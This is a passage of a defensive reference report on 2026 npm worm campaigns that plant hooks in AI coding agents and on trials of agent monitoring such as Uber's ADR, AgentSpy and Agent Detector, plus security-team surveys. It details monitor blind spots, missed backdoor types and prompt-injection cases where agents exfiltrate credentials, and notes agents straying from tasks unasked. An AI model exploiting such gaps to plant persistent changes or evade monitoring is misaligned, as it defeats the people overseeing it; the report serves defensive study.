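The order of clean-up steps matters because revoking a stolen token is usually among the first things a responder does. Deleting a planted hook is also not enough, because both services keep running without it. Fogel did not observe any files being deleted, since the team did not run the malware, and it is unclear whether any victim lost files this way. The threat was not limited to one sample, as NewMaxx had reported a similar response to revocation in the May wave.

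Fogel's own count also shows that the number of public repositories is a poor measure of the number of victims. The team found about 55 repositories of stolen data on two accounts, most of them on one. Both accounts went offline during the investigation, so the true total was probably higher.

### Later waves, from June to October

The attacks continued through the summer, but other people probably carried out some of the later ones. OpenSourceMalware reports that TeamPCP released the worm's source code in May, and Fogel describes another release through stolen accounts on 8 June. Since then, similar code has been weak evidence that attacks came from the same attacker.

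On 24 June, an attacker used one npm maintainer's account to publish more than 20 malicious versions of packages in under three seconds. The packages belonged to two data-processing projects, Leo Platform and RStreams. ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code* (2026) credits Microsoft with detecting this wave, which it identified as Miasma.

A larger variant, ChainDrop, appeared in early August. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reported more than 400 packages on 5 August, and Antipov (2026), in *Червь Shai-Hulud добрался до npm*, reported 444 on 16 August. The count may have grown slightly as the investigation continued. But TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* also appeared on 5 August. TechRadar may have counted malicious versions, which outnumbered packages by more than two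 to one in the May wave.

The two billion installs show how popular the packages are, and most of those downloads would have been clean versions. According to TechRadar, the attackers got in through GitHub accounts connected to popular libraries such as Keyv and Cacheable. It is unclear which agent settings, if any, ChainDrop changed.

On 28 August, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) described ten malicious versions of one package, all with valid provenance. In September, Aikido found a Shai-Hulud payload in four new npm releases. Woollacott's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (2026) reports that the payload got past npm's malware scanning even though researchers had already documented it. The article also describes a 111-day pause before this discovery. That pause would have begun around 20 May, but other variants were active in June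 and August, so it must refer only to this payload or strain.

Companies were also reinfecting themselves. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) describes cases from the incident response firm Sygnia in which a victim had published infected packages and used them internally. When the victim restored a rebuilt system, the old packages could bring the worm back. Reinfection did not require changing any agent's settings, so a responder who removes every planted hook may still have to rebuild the packages from a trusted source.

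The latest reported wave came on 8 October, when attackers compromised one version of the npm package for Tensorlake, a service for AI developers. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reports that the worm searched for Claude configuration files and cloud credentials. It also installed a service that deletes the user's home folder if someone revokes the stolen GitHub token, so an ordinary response to the theft could still harm the victim five months after NewMaxx's report.

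### Who noticed the attacks

The table gives the best available evidence on discovery. "Unclear" means that the public accounts conflict or leave the point open.

| Wave | Who found or first reported it | How long before someone noticed |
|---|---|---|
| SAP, 29 April | Unclear | Less than four hours, judging by SAP's clean versions |
| TanStack, 11 May | Ashish Kurmi of StepSecurity | No more than 20 minutes |
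| Microsoft's Python package, 19 May | Unclear; someone filed a public report with the project | No more than 95 minutes |
| Red Hat, 1 June | Aikido and OX Security | Unclear |
| Microsoft's repository, 5 June | Adnan Khan, an independent researcher | Probably hours; Microsoft had not disclosed it |
| Hades, 7 June | Socket or StepSecurity | Unclear |
| Leo Platform and RStreams, 24 June | Microsoft's threat researchers | Unclear |
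| ChainDrop, August | Aikido | Unclear |
| OpenAPI React Query Codegen, August | Socket | Unclear |
| Four npm releases, September | Aikido | Days at most |
| Tensorlake, 8 October | Unclear | Unclear |

Most known discoverers of these attacks are companies that inspect new releases on public registries. They can work quickly, as the TanStack case shows. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026) also credits an outside researcher with that discovery. Halting Problems credits Socket with discovering Hades, while Fogel credits StepSecurity. Both are companies that examine other people's packages.

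None of these accounts describes a victim's own security monitoring making the first discovery. Microsoft's researchers found the June wave in someone else's packages. The closest case is GitHub's shutdown of the 73 repositories, since Microsoft owns GitHub and both Kurmi and OpenSourceMalware attribute the shutdown's speed to an automated system. But that system handles abuse across GitHub, and what triggered it is unclear. Kurmi credits Khan with the first disclosure and with notifying the maintainers, so a person's report may have come first.

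Victims' monitoring may have caught more than this record suggests. A company that notices a strange process on a laptop has little reason to announce it, whereas firms such as Aikido and Socket win customers by publishing what they find. A security team that raised an alert an hour after a registry watcher published a warning would also get no credit. Many of the affected packages come from small open-source projects with no security team.

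What gave each attack away is also mostly unclear. In September, Aikido recognised a payload already on record. OpenSourceMalware points out that the malicious durabletask versions of 19 May had no matching release or build in the project's repository. That would have been a useful clue, but OpenSourceMalware does not report that anyone found them that way. The same check would have been less useful in the TanStack attack, because the attackers used the project's own build process. In the 5 June attack, a reviewer could have spotted that the description claimed a code change although no source code had changed, and that the date on it was six years old.

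The discovery times also apply to only part of each attack. It took twenty minutes to notice TanStack's public packages, but a settings file that the worm added to a company's private repository would not pass through npm, so a registry watcher could not see it. The accounts do not report how long such files typically stayed in place, which matters most for persistence, or how long the attackers had access before they published anything. Kurmi's timeline for the first durabletask attack shows that the attackers were preparing the malware three days before the upload.

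Incident reports also leave out attacks that nobody found. The worms were unusually easy to notice because they published hundreds of package versions within hours and left stolen data in public repositories. An attacker who stole one token and planted one hook in a private project would leave neither trace. Such attacks could be common or almost nonexistent, so nobody can use the 2026 reports to calculate what share of runtime backdoors security teams detect.

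## Trials of monitoring on working machines

Trials of monitoring give some indication of how often a company's own monitoring would notice a runtime backdoor, because the researchers know at least some of what the agents did. Public reports of attacks cannot show this. The main trials from 2026 tested a system that Uber runs on its employees' laptops, a recorder that observes agents from the operating system, and a detector for agents that a company never approved. Only Uber's system has run on thousands of working machines.

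### One file write in two sets of records

Suppose an agent adds a line to a settings file. EDR records which process changed the file and when. It does not record the user's request, the model's reasoning or the tool calls that led to the change, as Li, Hu and colleagues at Uber point out in *ADR* (2026). The EDR record therefore looks much the same whether the agent was following the user's request or instructions on a malicious web page.

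The agent's session log holds much of the missing information. However, *TraceLab* (2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex store the model's reasoning only in encrypted form, so an investigator can read what the agent did but not how it decided to do it. OpenClaw's transcripts do include reasoning, and *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) rates them as the richest evidence OpenClaw leaves.

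But session logs can also miss what a script does after an agent runs it. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a malicious skill that gets an agent to run a script, which uploads the user's private login keys and then does the job the user expected. The agent's log shows only one command that finished normally. The system calls, which are the requests that programs make to the operating system, show a program opening a key file and connecting to an outside address.

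A lifecycle hook may leave even less in the log. In the HookPry study, Li and colleagues place hooks outside the model's reasoning trace, so a log of the conversation may omit a command that the harness ran by itself. This is an inference, since none of these studies planted a hook and then checked the session log. What the log records probably differs between harnesses.

| Event | Record from the operating system | Agent's session log |
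|---|---|---|
| The agent edits a file with its own tool | A process changed the file | The request and the tool call |
| The agent runs a script that steals keys | The script's processes, and the files and addresses they used | One command and its output |
| The harness runs a hook | A process that the harness started | Possibly nothing, unless the hook returns text to the conversation (inferred) |

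Some harnesses can record hook activity. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, Claude Code can send a company a record of every hook registered at the start of a session, and further records when hooks start and finish. The registration record includes the event that triggers the hook and whether the hook came from user settings, project settings or a plugin, but not the command. An administrator has to turn this telemetry on, and recording the hook's full definition requires two more settings. Cline also produces records when it finds and runs hooks, but only with telemetry enabled.

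Comparing these registration records from one day to the next could be one of the more direct ways to find a planted hook. No published trial has measured how well this works.

### How Uber collects and judges agent sessions

Uber calls its system ADR, for Agentic AI Detection and Response. When Li, Hu and colleagues described it in May 2026, it had run on company MacBooks for more than ten months. It had reached over 7,200 machines and was processing more than 10,000 agent sessions a day.

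A small program on each laptop, called the sensor, reads the files in which Cursor, Cline and Claude Code store their sessions. It reconstructs the user's prompts, the agent's reasoning, and the calls to MCP tools with their arguments and results. It also records the laptop's MCP server settings and installed software packages. The Uber team does not list hooks, instruction files or agent memory among the data collected, although some changes to them would presumably appear in the sessions. The sensor may capture less of Claude Code's reasoning than the team describes if that reasoning is now encrypted in the logs.

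The sensor runs once an hour for about 0.18 seconds and sends its results to a central service. This puts little load on the laptop and gives investigators a full account afterwards, but it is too slow to stop an attack in progress.

A language model, GPT-4o in the published tests, first screens every event for warning signs such as a request involving credentials or a risky combination of ordinary steps. It is told to pass on anything doubtful. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, then investigates the flagged events. It can read the source code of the tool involved, look up known attack techniques and check the company's security policies. Newer models have since replaced both.

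Before deployment, the team also used AI agents to invent variations on known attacks and try them in an isolated environment. It added the most useful variations to the investigating model's reference material.

### Leaked credentials in production, attacks in tests

In production, ADR mainly found passwords, keys and other credentials that employees had accidentally shared outside the company's network. It found hundreds of these, in 26 categories. People soon received more alerts than they could review, and the credential had often left the company before the alert appeared.

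Uber added a hook to Cursor and Claude Code that checks each prompt for credentials and can block it before it is sent to the model. Of the 212 distinct items the hook flagged, 206 were real credentials. It uses fixed patterns, which suit credentials because many have a recognisable format. Li, Hu and colleagues found that such patterns fail against attacks that can only be recognised from context. Because Uber itself uses hooks, a new hook on a developer's machine is also not suspicious in itself.

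Analysts reviewed the sessions that ADR flagged and judged 34% to be real problems, most often leaked credentials. Another 17% were real but harmless, mainly the work of Uber's own security testers. The other 49% were false alarms, many from long sessions on large codebases. The Uber team regards many of these as reasonable caution about complicated sessions, but analysts still had to examine each one.

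The production results include no cases of an outside attacker or a runtime backdoor. There may have been none, or ADR may have missed them. Nobody independently checked the sessions that ADR did not flag, so the results don't show which explanation is correct.

ADR did detect attacks that the company staged. In one exercise, testers added their own tool to an assistant and tricked the assistant into running a malicious command. Another test recreated a published attack in which an email creates a work ticket with hidden instructions. When Cursor's agent read the ticket, it collected credentials from the laptop and sent them out. ADR flagged the hidden instructions, the credential access and the transfer. In both tests, the harm followed soon after the agent received the malicious instruction.

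### Two thirds of attacks, and no false alarms in 260 tasks

For a more systematic test, the Uber team built ADR-Bench, a set of 302 tasks that use 133 MCP servers. Forty-two tasks contain an attack or a breach of company policy, and the other 260 are harmless. The average task involves 28.5 tool calls, so the detector has to find a few bad steps among many ordinary ones.

| Detector | Attacks detected, of 42 | False alarms, of 260 |
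|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 |

ADR was clearly the best of the four, though it had some advantage because its developers had based the benchmark on their experience at Uber. Its results varied by type of attack. It detected all nine attacks that bypassed security controls or disrupted operations, 13 of 19 that gained initial access or ran malicious actions, and only one of five that abused permissions. It detected five of the nine attacks in the group closest to planted text, which includes poisoned data and lasting changes to an agent's goals.

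The screening model seems to have caused some of the misses, even though it was instructed to err on the side of caution. Removing it and sending everything to the investigating model raised the share of attacks detected from 67% to about 80%. This setup also produced two false alarms and cost 29% more per task.

As with the earlier scanner test on 40 harmless plugin bundles, the true false-positive rate could be above zero even though the small sample produced no false alarms. If each harmless task has an independent probability *p* of causing a false alarm, the probability of seeing none in 260 tasks is (1 − *p*)²⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.15%. The result is thus compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a false-positive rate of about 1.15%. At 10,000 sessions a day, nearly all of them harmless, that rate would produce about 115 false alarms a day.

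The true rate could be much lower, or it could be higher on different work. On AgentDojo, an older set of prompt injection attacks, ADR detected all 38 attacks and raised three false alarms on 55 harmless tasks (5.5%).

False alarms make up a larger share of alerts when attacks are rare. ADR-Bench has one attack for about every six harmless tasks, so a false-alarm rate of 1.15% would produce only about three false alarms beside the 28 real ones. If one session in 10,000 were an attack, Uber would have three attacks over three days. ADR would detect two of them and raise about 345 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in 170 would be real. If an analyst spent ten minutes on each alert, a single day's false alarms would take 19 hours.

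A team in that position has to hire more analysts, ignore some alerts or make the detector less sensitive. Uber chose a setting that keeps false alarms low, which is probably one reason ADR missed a third of the attacks. The models are cheap by comparison. ADR cost 2.4 cents per benchmark task, or about $240 a day for 10,000 sessions if a real session costs the same.

A test would need about 30,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one in 10,000 sessions. Uber processes that many sessions in three days. Li, Hu and colleagues report what share of the alerts were false but not how many alerts there were, so the false-alarm rate per session in production remains unknown.

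### AgentSpy and the attack that did no harm yet

AgentSpy runs the agent in a small virtual machine and records the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every program it starts, instead of relying on the agent's own record. Fixed rules raise an alert if a program reads credentials, changes files outside the agent's workspace, runs software from an untrusted location, gains extra privileges or contacts an address that the task does not need. Because no language model judges the evidence, an attacker cannot influence the verdict with text that ends up in the records.

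In an October 2026 paper, Bühler and colleagues tested these rules with five attacks from Skill-Inject, a published collection of malicious skills. The attacks were data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and a backdoor. Codex CLI ran each task five times with an instruction that led it to the malicious script and five times without it, for 50 runs. The researchers used an older OpenAI model because such attacks were known to succeed often against it.

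The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction. AgentSpy detected 14 of these attacks, and the four it missed were the only completed backdoors. It raised no alert in the 32 runs without a completed attack.

In the backdoor case, the script added an outside destination to the project's Git settings. A later upload could send code there, but the agent uploaded nothing during the run. The change stayed inside the workspace, where agents are allowed to write, and caused no network traffic, and none of the rules covers such a change.

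Bühler and colleagues suggest a custom rule that flags any new destination added during a task that has no reason to add one. This rule would probably detect this attack, but a team would need a similar rule for every kind of setting an attacker might change, and would have to decide which tasks have a good reason to change each setting.

The 50 runs repeat only five attacks, so the overall recall of 78% is less informative than the complete split between the backdoor and the other four attacks. The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence, because 32 clean runs are consistent with a false-positive rate of up to almost 9%, by the same calculation as for ADR.

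Another part of the study shows why unusual behaviour is a poor sign of an attack. It covered 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed every test. In 16 of them, the agent did something unrelated to the task in at least one run. In eight, it used the network in a way nobody had asked for. None of these runs involved an attacker, so a rule that flagged every unexpected connection would also flag agents that had only strayed from their task.

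AgentSpy needs a prepared virtual machine, so it is better suited to testing a skill before a company approves it than to monitoring developers' laptops. Recording did not measurably slow the agent, but the comparison had too few runs to detect anything except a large slowdown.

### Agents that a software inventory cannot see

A company cannot check an agent's settings if it does not know the agent exists. For *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built Agent Detector, a Windows program to find agents that employees use without approval, and evaluated it in November 2026.

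Many companies already keep a software inventory, a list of the products installed on each machine. An inventory can list Claude Code or Cursor, but it misses home-made agents. Such an agent may be a short Python script with no installer, so the inventory lists only Python. It also misses most of the software that serves agents, such as MCP servers and gateways that employees run themselves. An attacker could plant a change in any of these programs, and a responder working from the inventory would not know to look there.

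A program that keeps a connection open and runs commands could be an agent or an ordinary automation script, so behaviour alone does not identify such agents either. Canale and Soulis tested this with "behavioural twins", harmless scripts that do exactly what an agent does but connect to a service unrelated to AI. Agent Detector therefore also checks which service a program is connected to, the program's settings, and what is installed on the machine.

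One trial of Agent Detector ran 12 artificial agents and nine harmless programs on a single workstation, five times each. Agent Detector found all 12 agents in most runs and flagged none of the harmless programs. Two simple rules based only on behaviour found nine and ten agents, but each also flagged four harmless programs, including all three twins. A search for the names of known AI programs found none of the agents.

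These figures are a best case for Agent Detector. The researchers had corrected two of its rules after earlier versions failed on some of the same cases, and they scanned each agent within seconds of starting it. When they scanned an agent that worked in short bursts at random moments, they found it in only 15 of 40 scans. For some AI services, the program could identify a connection for no more than five minutes after it opened. In normal use the program scans once an hour, so it would miss many agents that an inventory also misses. It also cannot detect agents inside a virtual machine on the same laptop.

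Agent Detector looks for unapproved agents, not for changes to approved ones. If a company has approved Claude Code, a copy with a planted hook would still count as approved. The program does report settings that send model requests to an unfamiliar address, one of the changes described earlier, but the test of this feature used an artificial agent rather than an altered project file. Agent Detector reads the MCP settings in a user's folder but not those inside projects, where a shared repository could deliver malicious settings.

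### Endpoint, gateway and harness compared

A security team can collect records on the laptop (the endpoint), at a gateway that agents' network traffic passes through, or inside the harness.

| Where the records come from | What they capture | What they miss | Cost and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint: EDR | Processes, file changes and connections, including those a hook causes | The user's request and the text that led the agent to act | Many companies already have it; it holds little conversation text |
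| Endpoint: session files, as in ADR | Prompts, tool calls and MCP settings | Much of what scripts do; possibly hooks; harnesses that the sensor cannot read | Little load on the laptop, but models and people must review the sessions; it stores employees' prompts |
| Network gateway | Requests to models and to remote MCP tools | Local files, processes and models; usually what a hook does on the laptop | Harnesses must send their traffic through it; it can read whole conversations |
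| Harness telemetry | Tool calls, approvals and, in some harnesses, hooks | What a program does after it starts; sessions with telemetry off | Built into the harness; hiding prompts protects privacy but removes context |

Uber considered a gateway but decided not to rely on one. Li, Hu and colleagues accept that a gateway is easier to build, but it would have required changes to the harnesses, did not work with streamed responses, and would have missed the settings and installed packages on each laptop. Ordinary network monitoring reveals even less. Canale and Soulis explain that it shows an encrypted connection to an AI service but not which program opened it. It also shows nothing when a laptop is outside the company's network or uses a model stored on the laptop.

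No single data source covers both the user's request and its effects, so some teams combine sources. In *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic*, Niemi describes how the security team at the software company Elastic collects Claude Code's telemetry and matches it with EDR records by time and machine. The telemetry shows what the user asked and which command the agent chose, and EDR shows the file activity and network connections that followed. Niemi gives no detection results.

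*AgentSight* (2025) automates a similar match between an agent's messages to the model and operating system events, while slowing the system by less than 3%. Such a record might also expose a planted hook, because the hook's command would have no matching tool call from the model, but this is untested. Legitimate hooks leave the same pattern, so a team would still need a list of approved hooks.

Complete records also take up a lot of storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends storing identifiers, labels and hashes (short fingerprints of the content), with pointers to the full text. This saves space, but a hash can only confirm that a text has not changed, so an investigator needs the text itself to read a planted instruction.

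Missing records are another problem. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) argues that a team should treat a session that never reached the collector as missing, not as safe. It also recommends keeping the log store and the log-signing key where the agent's tools can't reach them, since a transcript that the agent can rewrite is poor evidence. Niemi reports that Claude Cowork, a related Anthropic product, gives no warning if network rules block its telemetry, so a team needs some way to notice when a machine stops sending records.

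Privacy limits what companies can collect. Claude Code's telemetry leaves out prompts and the details of tool calls by default. This protects employees, but an analyst may see that the agent ran a shell command without seeing the command itself or the user's request. Uber collects prompts, removes credentials from them where it can, and lets only security staff read them.

Canale and Soulis warn that Agent Detector's hourly results add up to a timeline of when each person works with an agent, even though the tool reads no prompts or conversations. They advise companies covered by the EU's data protection law to assume they need a formal assessment before using such a tool. In France, a company with at least 50 employees must also consult its works council first.

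### No test of a backdoor that waits for weeks

None of these trials planted a backdoor, left it in place during weeks of ordinary work and then checked whether anyone had noticed. AgentSpy starts every run from the same clean state and stops recording when the task ends. Agent Detector's tests lasted minutes and contained no backdoor. ADR-Bench includes attacks on an agent's long-term goals, but it scores each task separately. Uber's deployment ran for long enough, but Li, Hu and colleagues report no such test.

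The results may therefore overstate how well ADR detects a dormant backdoor. ADR checks whether an agent's actions in a session fit the user's request, and a session that only plants a rule may look normal. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues described earlier, Claude Code leaked private information far less often in the session where it first read a planted rule than in later ones. A detector might well catch the later leak, but the security team would still have to find the earlier session to learn where the rule came from.

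A company can investigate an old session only while its records last. Uber keeps its records for 13 months. Claude Code deletes the transcripts on a developer's machine after 30 days by default, according to Anthropic. If a planted rule first takes effect after six weeks, a company that kept no other copy may no longer have the transcript of the session in which it was planted.

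## Surveys of security teams

The non-profit Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January about the AI agents in their organisations. While 68% claimed high visibility of their agents, 82% had found at least one agent in the past year that they had not known about, and 41% had done so more than once. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

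If both percentages refer to all respondents, at least half of the respondents both claimed high visibility and had found an unknown agent, because the percentages add up to 150%. That is at least 73% of those who claimed high visibility.

These answers don't necessarily contradict each other. A team that installed a good discovery tool last summer might have found a dozen unknown agents and could reasonably claim high visibility by January. The other 18% would include teams that found none because they never looked, so the 82% partly reflects how hard teams looked. The Alliance's headline that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents overstates the finding, because agents are no longer unknown once they have been discovered.

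Still, the figures show that a team's confidence is poor evidence that its list of agents is complete. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) suggests that many organisations can see enough to run their agents day to day, but not enough to be sure that their controls cover every agent. In Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026), Token's chief executive describes security leaders who first say they have visibility and then qualify the answer. They can see the deployments their company approved but may miss coding agents on individual laptops. Token has a commercial interest in this account, but it fits what Canale and Soulis found about software inventories.

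### From 6% to 84%, depending on the wording

Other surveys asked similar questions and got very different answers. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) covers an October 2026 report in which 84% of respondents claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), only 47% of security executives agreed with the statement "I know where my agents are", and fewer than 30% agreed strongly. IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* reports that 23% of more than 1,600 leaders surveyed by Rubrik claimed full visibility, a figure Rubrik's researchers thought was probably too high.

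The lowest figure, 6%, comes from Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report 2026* (2026). It covers only respondents with complete visibility, defined as seeing all AI activity, including prompts, uploads and MCP traffic. Another 45% chose "partial", meaning they could see approved applications but not unapproved ones. The publisher's headline is that 94% have gaps, but about half of the same respondents reported at least partial visibility.

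Backslash Security sponsored the 2026 AI survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and reports two of its results more strongly than SANS does. Backslash sells a product that finds agents on laptops. In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), 63% of practitioners said they lacked a clear view of where their organisations used AI models and what data those models could expose, up from 56% a year earlier. They named this as a governance challenge, in answer to a question about AI models in general. Backslash's *The 2026 SANS AI Survey* (2026) says that 63% "cannot see" where AI is running or what it can reach. It also says that 16% of organisations monitor continuously, whereas the 16% in Bromiley (2026) named monitoring for breaches as part of their governance work.

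The share of respondents whose organisations used AI in their security strategy rose from 50% to 78% over the same year, so many teams probably had more AI to track. The rise from 56% to 63% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that teams got worse at tracking it.

### Agents missing from the list

Surveys often use "visibility" to mean several things. A team can miss a runtime backdoor because it does not know the agent exists, because nothing recorded what the agent did, because nobody reviewed the record, or because the reviewer did not know what normal activity looks like. A better inventory of agents fixes only the first problem, and more logging may make it less likely that anyone reviews the records.

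Two other surveys also covered whether organisations know which agents they have. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), 21% of organisations keep an agent registry that updates in real time, and another 32% keep one that doesn't. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports on a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), in which 47% could not reliably inventory all their agents.

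Even a known agent may have no clear owner. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey with Zenity, reported in *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), only 15% of respondents said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner. The most common answer, from 34%, was between a quarter and a half. A defined owner helps investigators because a malicious hook looks much like a legitimate one, and the owner can say whether they added it.

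Responsibility for monitoring is also unclear in many companies. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reports that 38% of IT operations and engineering staff said their organisation had not clearly defined who monitors AI. In the same survey, 42% said their main obstacle to observing AI was that another team was responsible for it. These respondents did not work in security, so some may not have known what their security colleagues were doing.

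### Actions that nobody can reconstruct

In Zorz's report, the same people answered a broad question about visibility and a narrower one. While 84% claimed visibility, only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes, so at least 35% claimed visibility without being able to audit everything.

Other surveys found the problem to be similarly common. In EMA's survey, 46% of respondents could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's activity over the past 30 days. *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI* (Riley, 2026) reports that two in five organisations could not reconstruct what an agent had done. In the Alliance's survey with the identity company Strata, only 28% could reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system in all their environments, and another 46% could in some.

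These figures mainly measure whether records exist. They probably overstate how many teams could trace a planted hook, because a respondent who says "every action" is likely thinking of the agent's tool calls. As the previous section explained, those calls may not include commands that the harness runs by itself.

Palo Alto Networks also found that 53% of organisations log agent activity under a developer's identity or access token. An investigator then has to work out whether the developer or the agent took each action. A planted hook adds a third possibility, since it can make the harness run a command under the same account without either of them choosing it.

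### Records that people check late

In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey with Token, 59% of respondents described their monitoring as periodic (*Autonomous but Not Controlled*, 2026), and 16% monitored continuously in real time (Simko, *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, 2026). These are the most direct figures on whether anyone reviews the records.

Relying on periodic review is less of a problem for detecting a runtime backdoor than for detecting a quick theft. A theft may be over within seconds, while a planted hook will normally still be in the settings file when somebody checks a week later. However, the review has to include that file, and the survey results don't show what respondents checked.

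EMA asked how organisations would catch an agent acting outside its intended scope. Of the respondents, 32% said they could detect and contain it automatically within minutes, and 55% said they would need hours and manual work. Another 8% would catch it only at a scheduled review, and 4% only after it had done measurable harm.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) reports that 58% of respondents to the Alliance's survey with Zenity said detection and response took five hours or longer. This figure combines detection time and response time, so a team that notices an attack in ten minutes and spends a day cleaning up gives the same answer as one that takes a day to notice. It also leaves out attacks that nobody detected, which would include any hooks that stay in place unnoticed for months.

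Cybersecurity Insiders asked whether organisations could prevent a risky agent action, such as deleting a code repository, before it happened. 9% said yes, 24% could prevent some actions, 35% would see the action only in the logs afterwards, and 32% had no visibility of agent actions. The report's summary says that 91% discover what an agent did only after it has acted, but that figure includes the 24% who can prevent some actions and the 32% who might never discover them. The 35% is the best figure here for organisations that rely on logs after the event.

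### No settled idea of normal behaviour

Even a prompt review of good records may fail if the reviewer can't recognise unusual activity. Security teams often compare new events against a baseline, which is a description of normal activity. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites a November report by Abnormal AI in which nearly half of respondents said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents. About two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective.

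Surprisingly few respondents fall in the middle. Some companies may run a few agents with narrow, repetitive jobs that are easy to describe, while others give developers agents whose tasks change from hour to hour. Respondents may also have understood "baseline" differently. A list of the servers an agent usually contacts is much easier to keep than a description of what it should do for each request.

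Roughly half of the organisations kept baselines for agents, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins. Yet about 72% thought they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities, the accounts that software uses to log in, than from people. That confidence is more plausible for a backup program that runs at the same time every night than for agents, which choose their own steps. In the AgentSpy experiments, agents sometimes strayed from their tasks even without an attacker.

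Few teams measure how much their tools miss. Bromiley reports that 25% of practitioners track the recall of their AI security tools and 17% formally track the false-positive rate. The most common measure was time and cost saved, which could improve even as a tool missed more attacks.

In the Alliance's survey with Zenity, 16% of respondents had high confidence in their ability to detect threats specific to agents, and 44% had low confidence or none. Of the questions in all the surveys, this one comes closest to covering detection as a whole, but any of the four failures could explain a respondent's lack of confidence.

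| Survey | Sponsor or publisher | Respondents and date | What respondents were answering | What the answers measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance with Token | Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | How visible agents and autonomous workflows are; whether unknown ones turned up; how monitoring works | Unknown agents; late review |
| Cloud Security Alliance with Zenity | Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals, September and November 2025 | How many agents have an owner; how long detection and response take | Ownership; a mixture of all four failures |
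| Cloud Security Alliance with Strata | Strata Identity | Published February 2026 | Whether a registry exists; whether actions are traceable | Unknown agents; missing records |
| Cybersecurity Insiders | Netskope | 1,253 security and IT professionals, early 2026 | How much AI use is visible; whether risky actions are preventable | Unknown AI use; missing records; late review |
| Okta | Okta | 306 security executives, June 2026 | Agreement with "I know where my agents are" | Unknown agents |
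| Bromiley | Backslash Security | 536 practitioners and 57 leaders, published July 2026 | Which governance challenges they face | Unknown AI use and access, not only agents |
| SecureWorld | Cequence Security | 202 IT and security leaders, published August 2026 | Whether they have an inventory and a 30-day record | Unknown agents; missing records |
| Palmer | Splunk, part of Cisco | 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff, published October 2026 | Who is responsible for monitoring AI | Ownership |
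| Zorz | Unclear; an Illumio executive commented on the results | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, published October 2026 | Whether they can see and audit every agent action | Missing records |
| Pogorelec | Abnormal AI | Security professionals, published November 2026 | How well they keep baselines for agents | No idea of normal |
| Riley | Palo Alto Networks | 2,800 security executives and practitioners, published November 2026 | Whether they can reconstruct an agent's actions | Missing records |

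### Who paid, who answered and what they meant

Most of the sponsors sell products for the gaps their surveys report. Simko's article, for example, presents the Token survey's results and then describes how Token's product addresses the gaps. A sponsor can influence which questions people answer and which results appear in the headline. This doesn't make the answers false, and the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the data in the surveys with Token and Zenity.

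The surveys are also less independent than a reader might assume from their number. The Alliance conducted three of them. Zenity paid for one of those three, and its *Poisoned Wells and Pure Springs* (2026) also promotes the SANS report, which Backslash sponsored. When several vendors use the same few results, a reader may think that separate studies confirmed them.

Large samples can still be unrepresentative. Cybersecurity Insiders gives a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points, the standard figure for a random sample of 1,253 people. That margin accounts for chance but not for differences between people who answer a security survey and people who ignore it. SANS included only people whose organisations used AI or planned to. A third of Okta's respondents were in the UK and a quarter in Japan, so its "global" average depends heavily on those two countries.

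Answers also vary with the respondent's job. SANS asked leaders and practitioners, in identical wording, whether their organisation had a formal AI risk programme. Half of the leaders said yes, compared with 36% of practitioners. With only 57 leaders in the sample, the gap is barely statistically significant at the 95% level, but it is a reason for caution with surveys that question only executives.

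Respondents may also interpret the questions differently. The Alliance's survey with Token covered "autonomous workflows" as well as agents, and many of the unknown ones turned up in scripting environments or online services with built-in automation. A company could therefore count a simple automated workflow that has none of the settings or memory described in this reference.

The meaning of "incident" varies at least as much. In the Token survey, 65% reported an incident involving an agent in the past year, compared with 47% in the Zenity survey a few months earlier. Zorz's figure is three in four, but it includes warning signs and other AI-related security issues. No respondent in the Token survey reported an incident without material business impact, which suggests that many people call something an incident only if it does harm, and so would not count a dormant backdoor.

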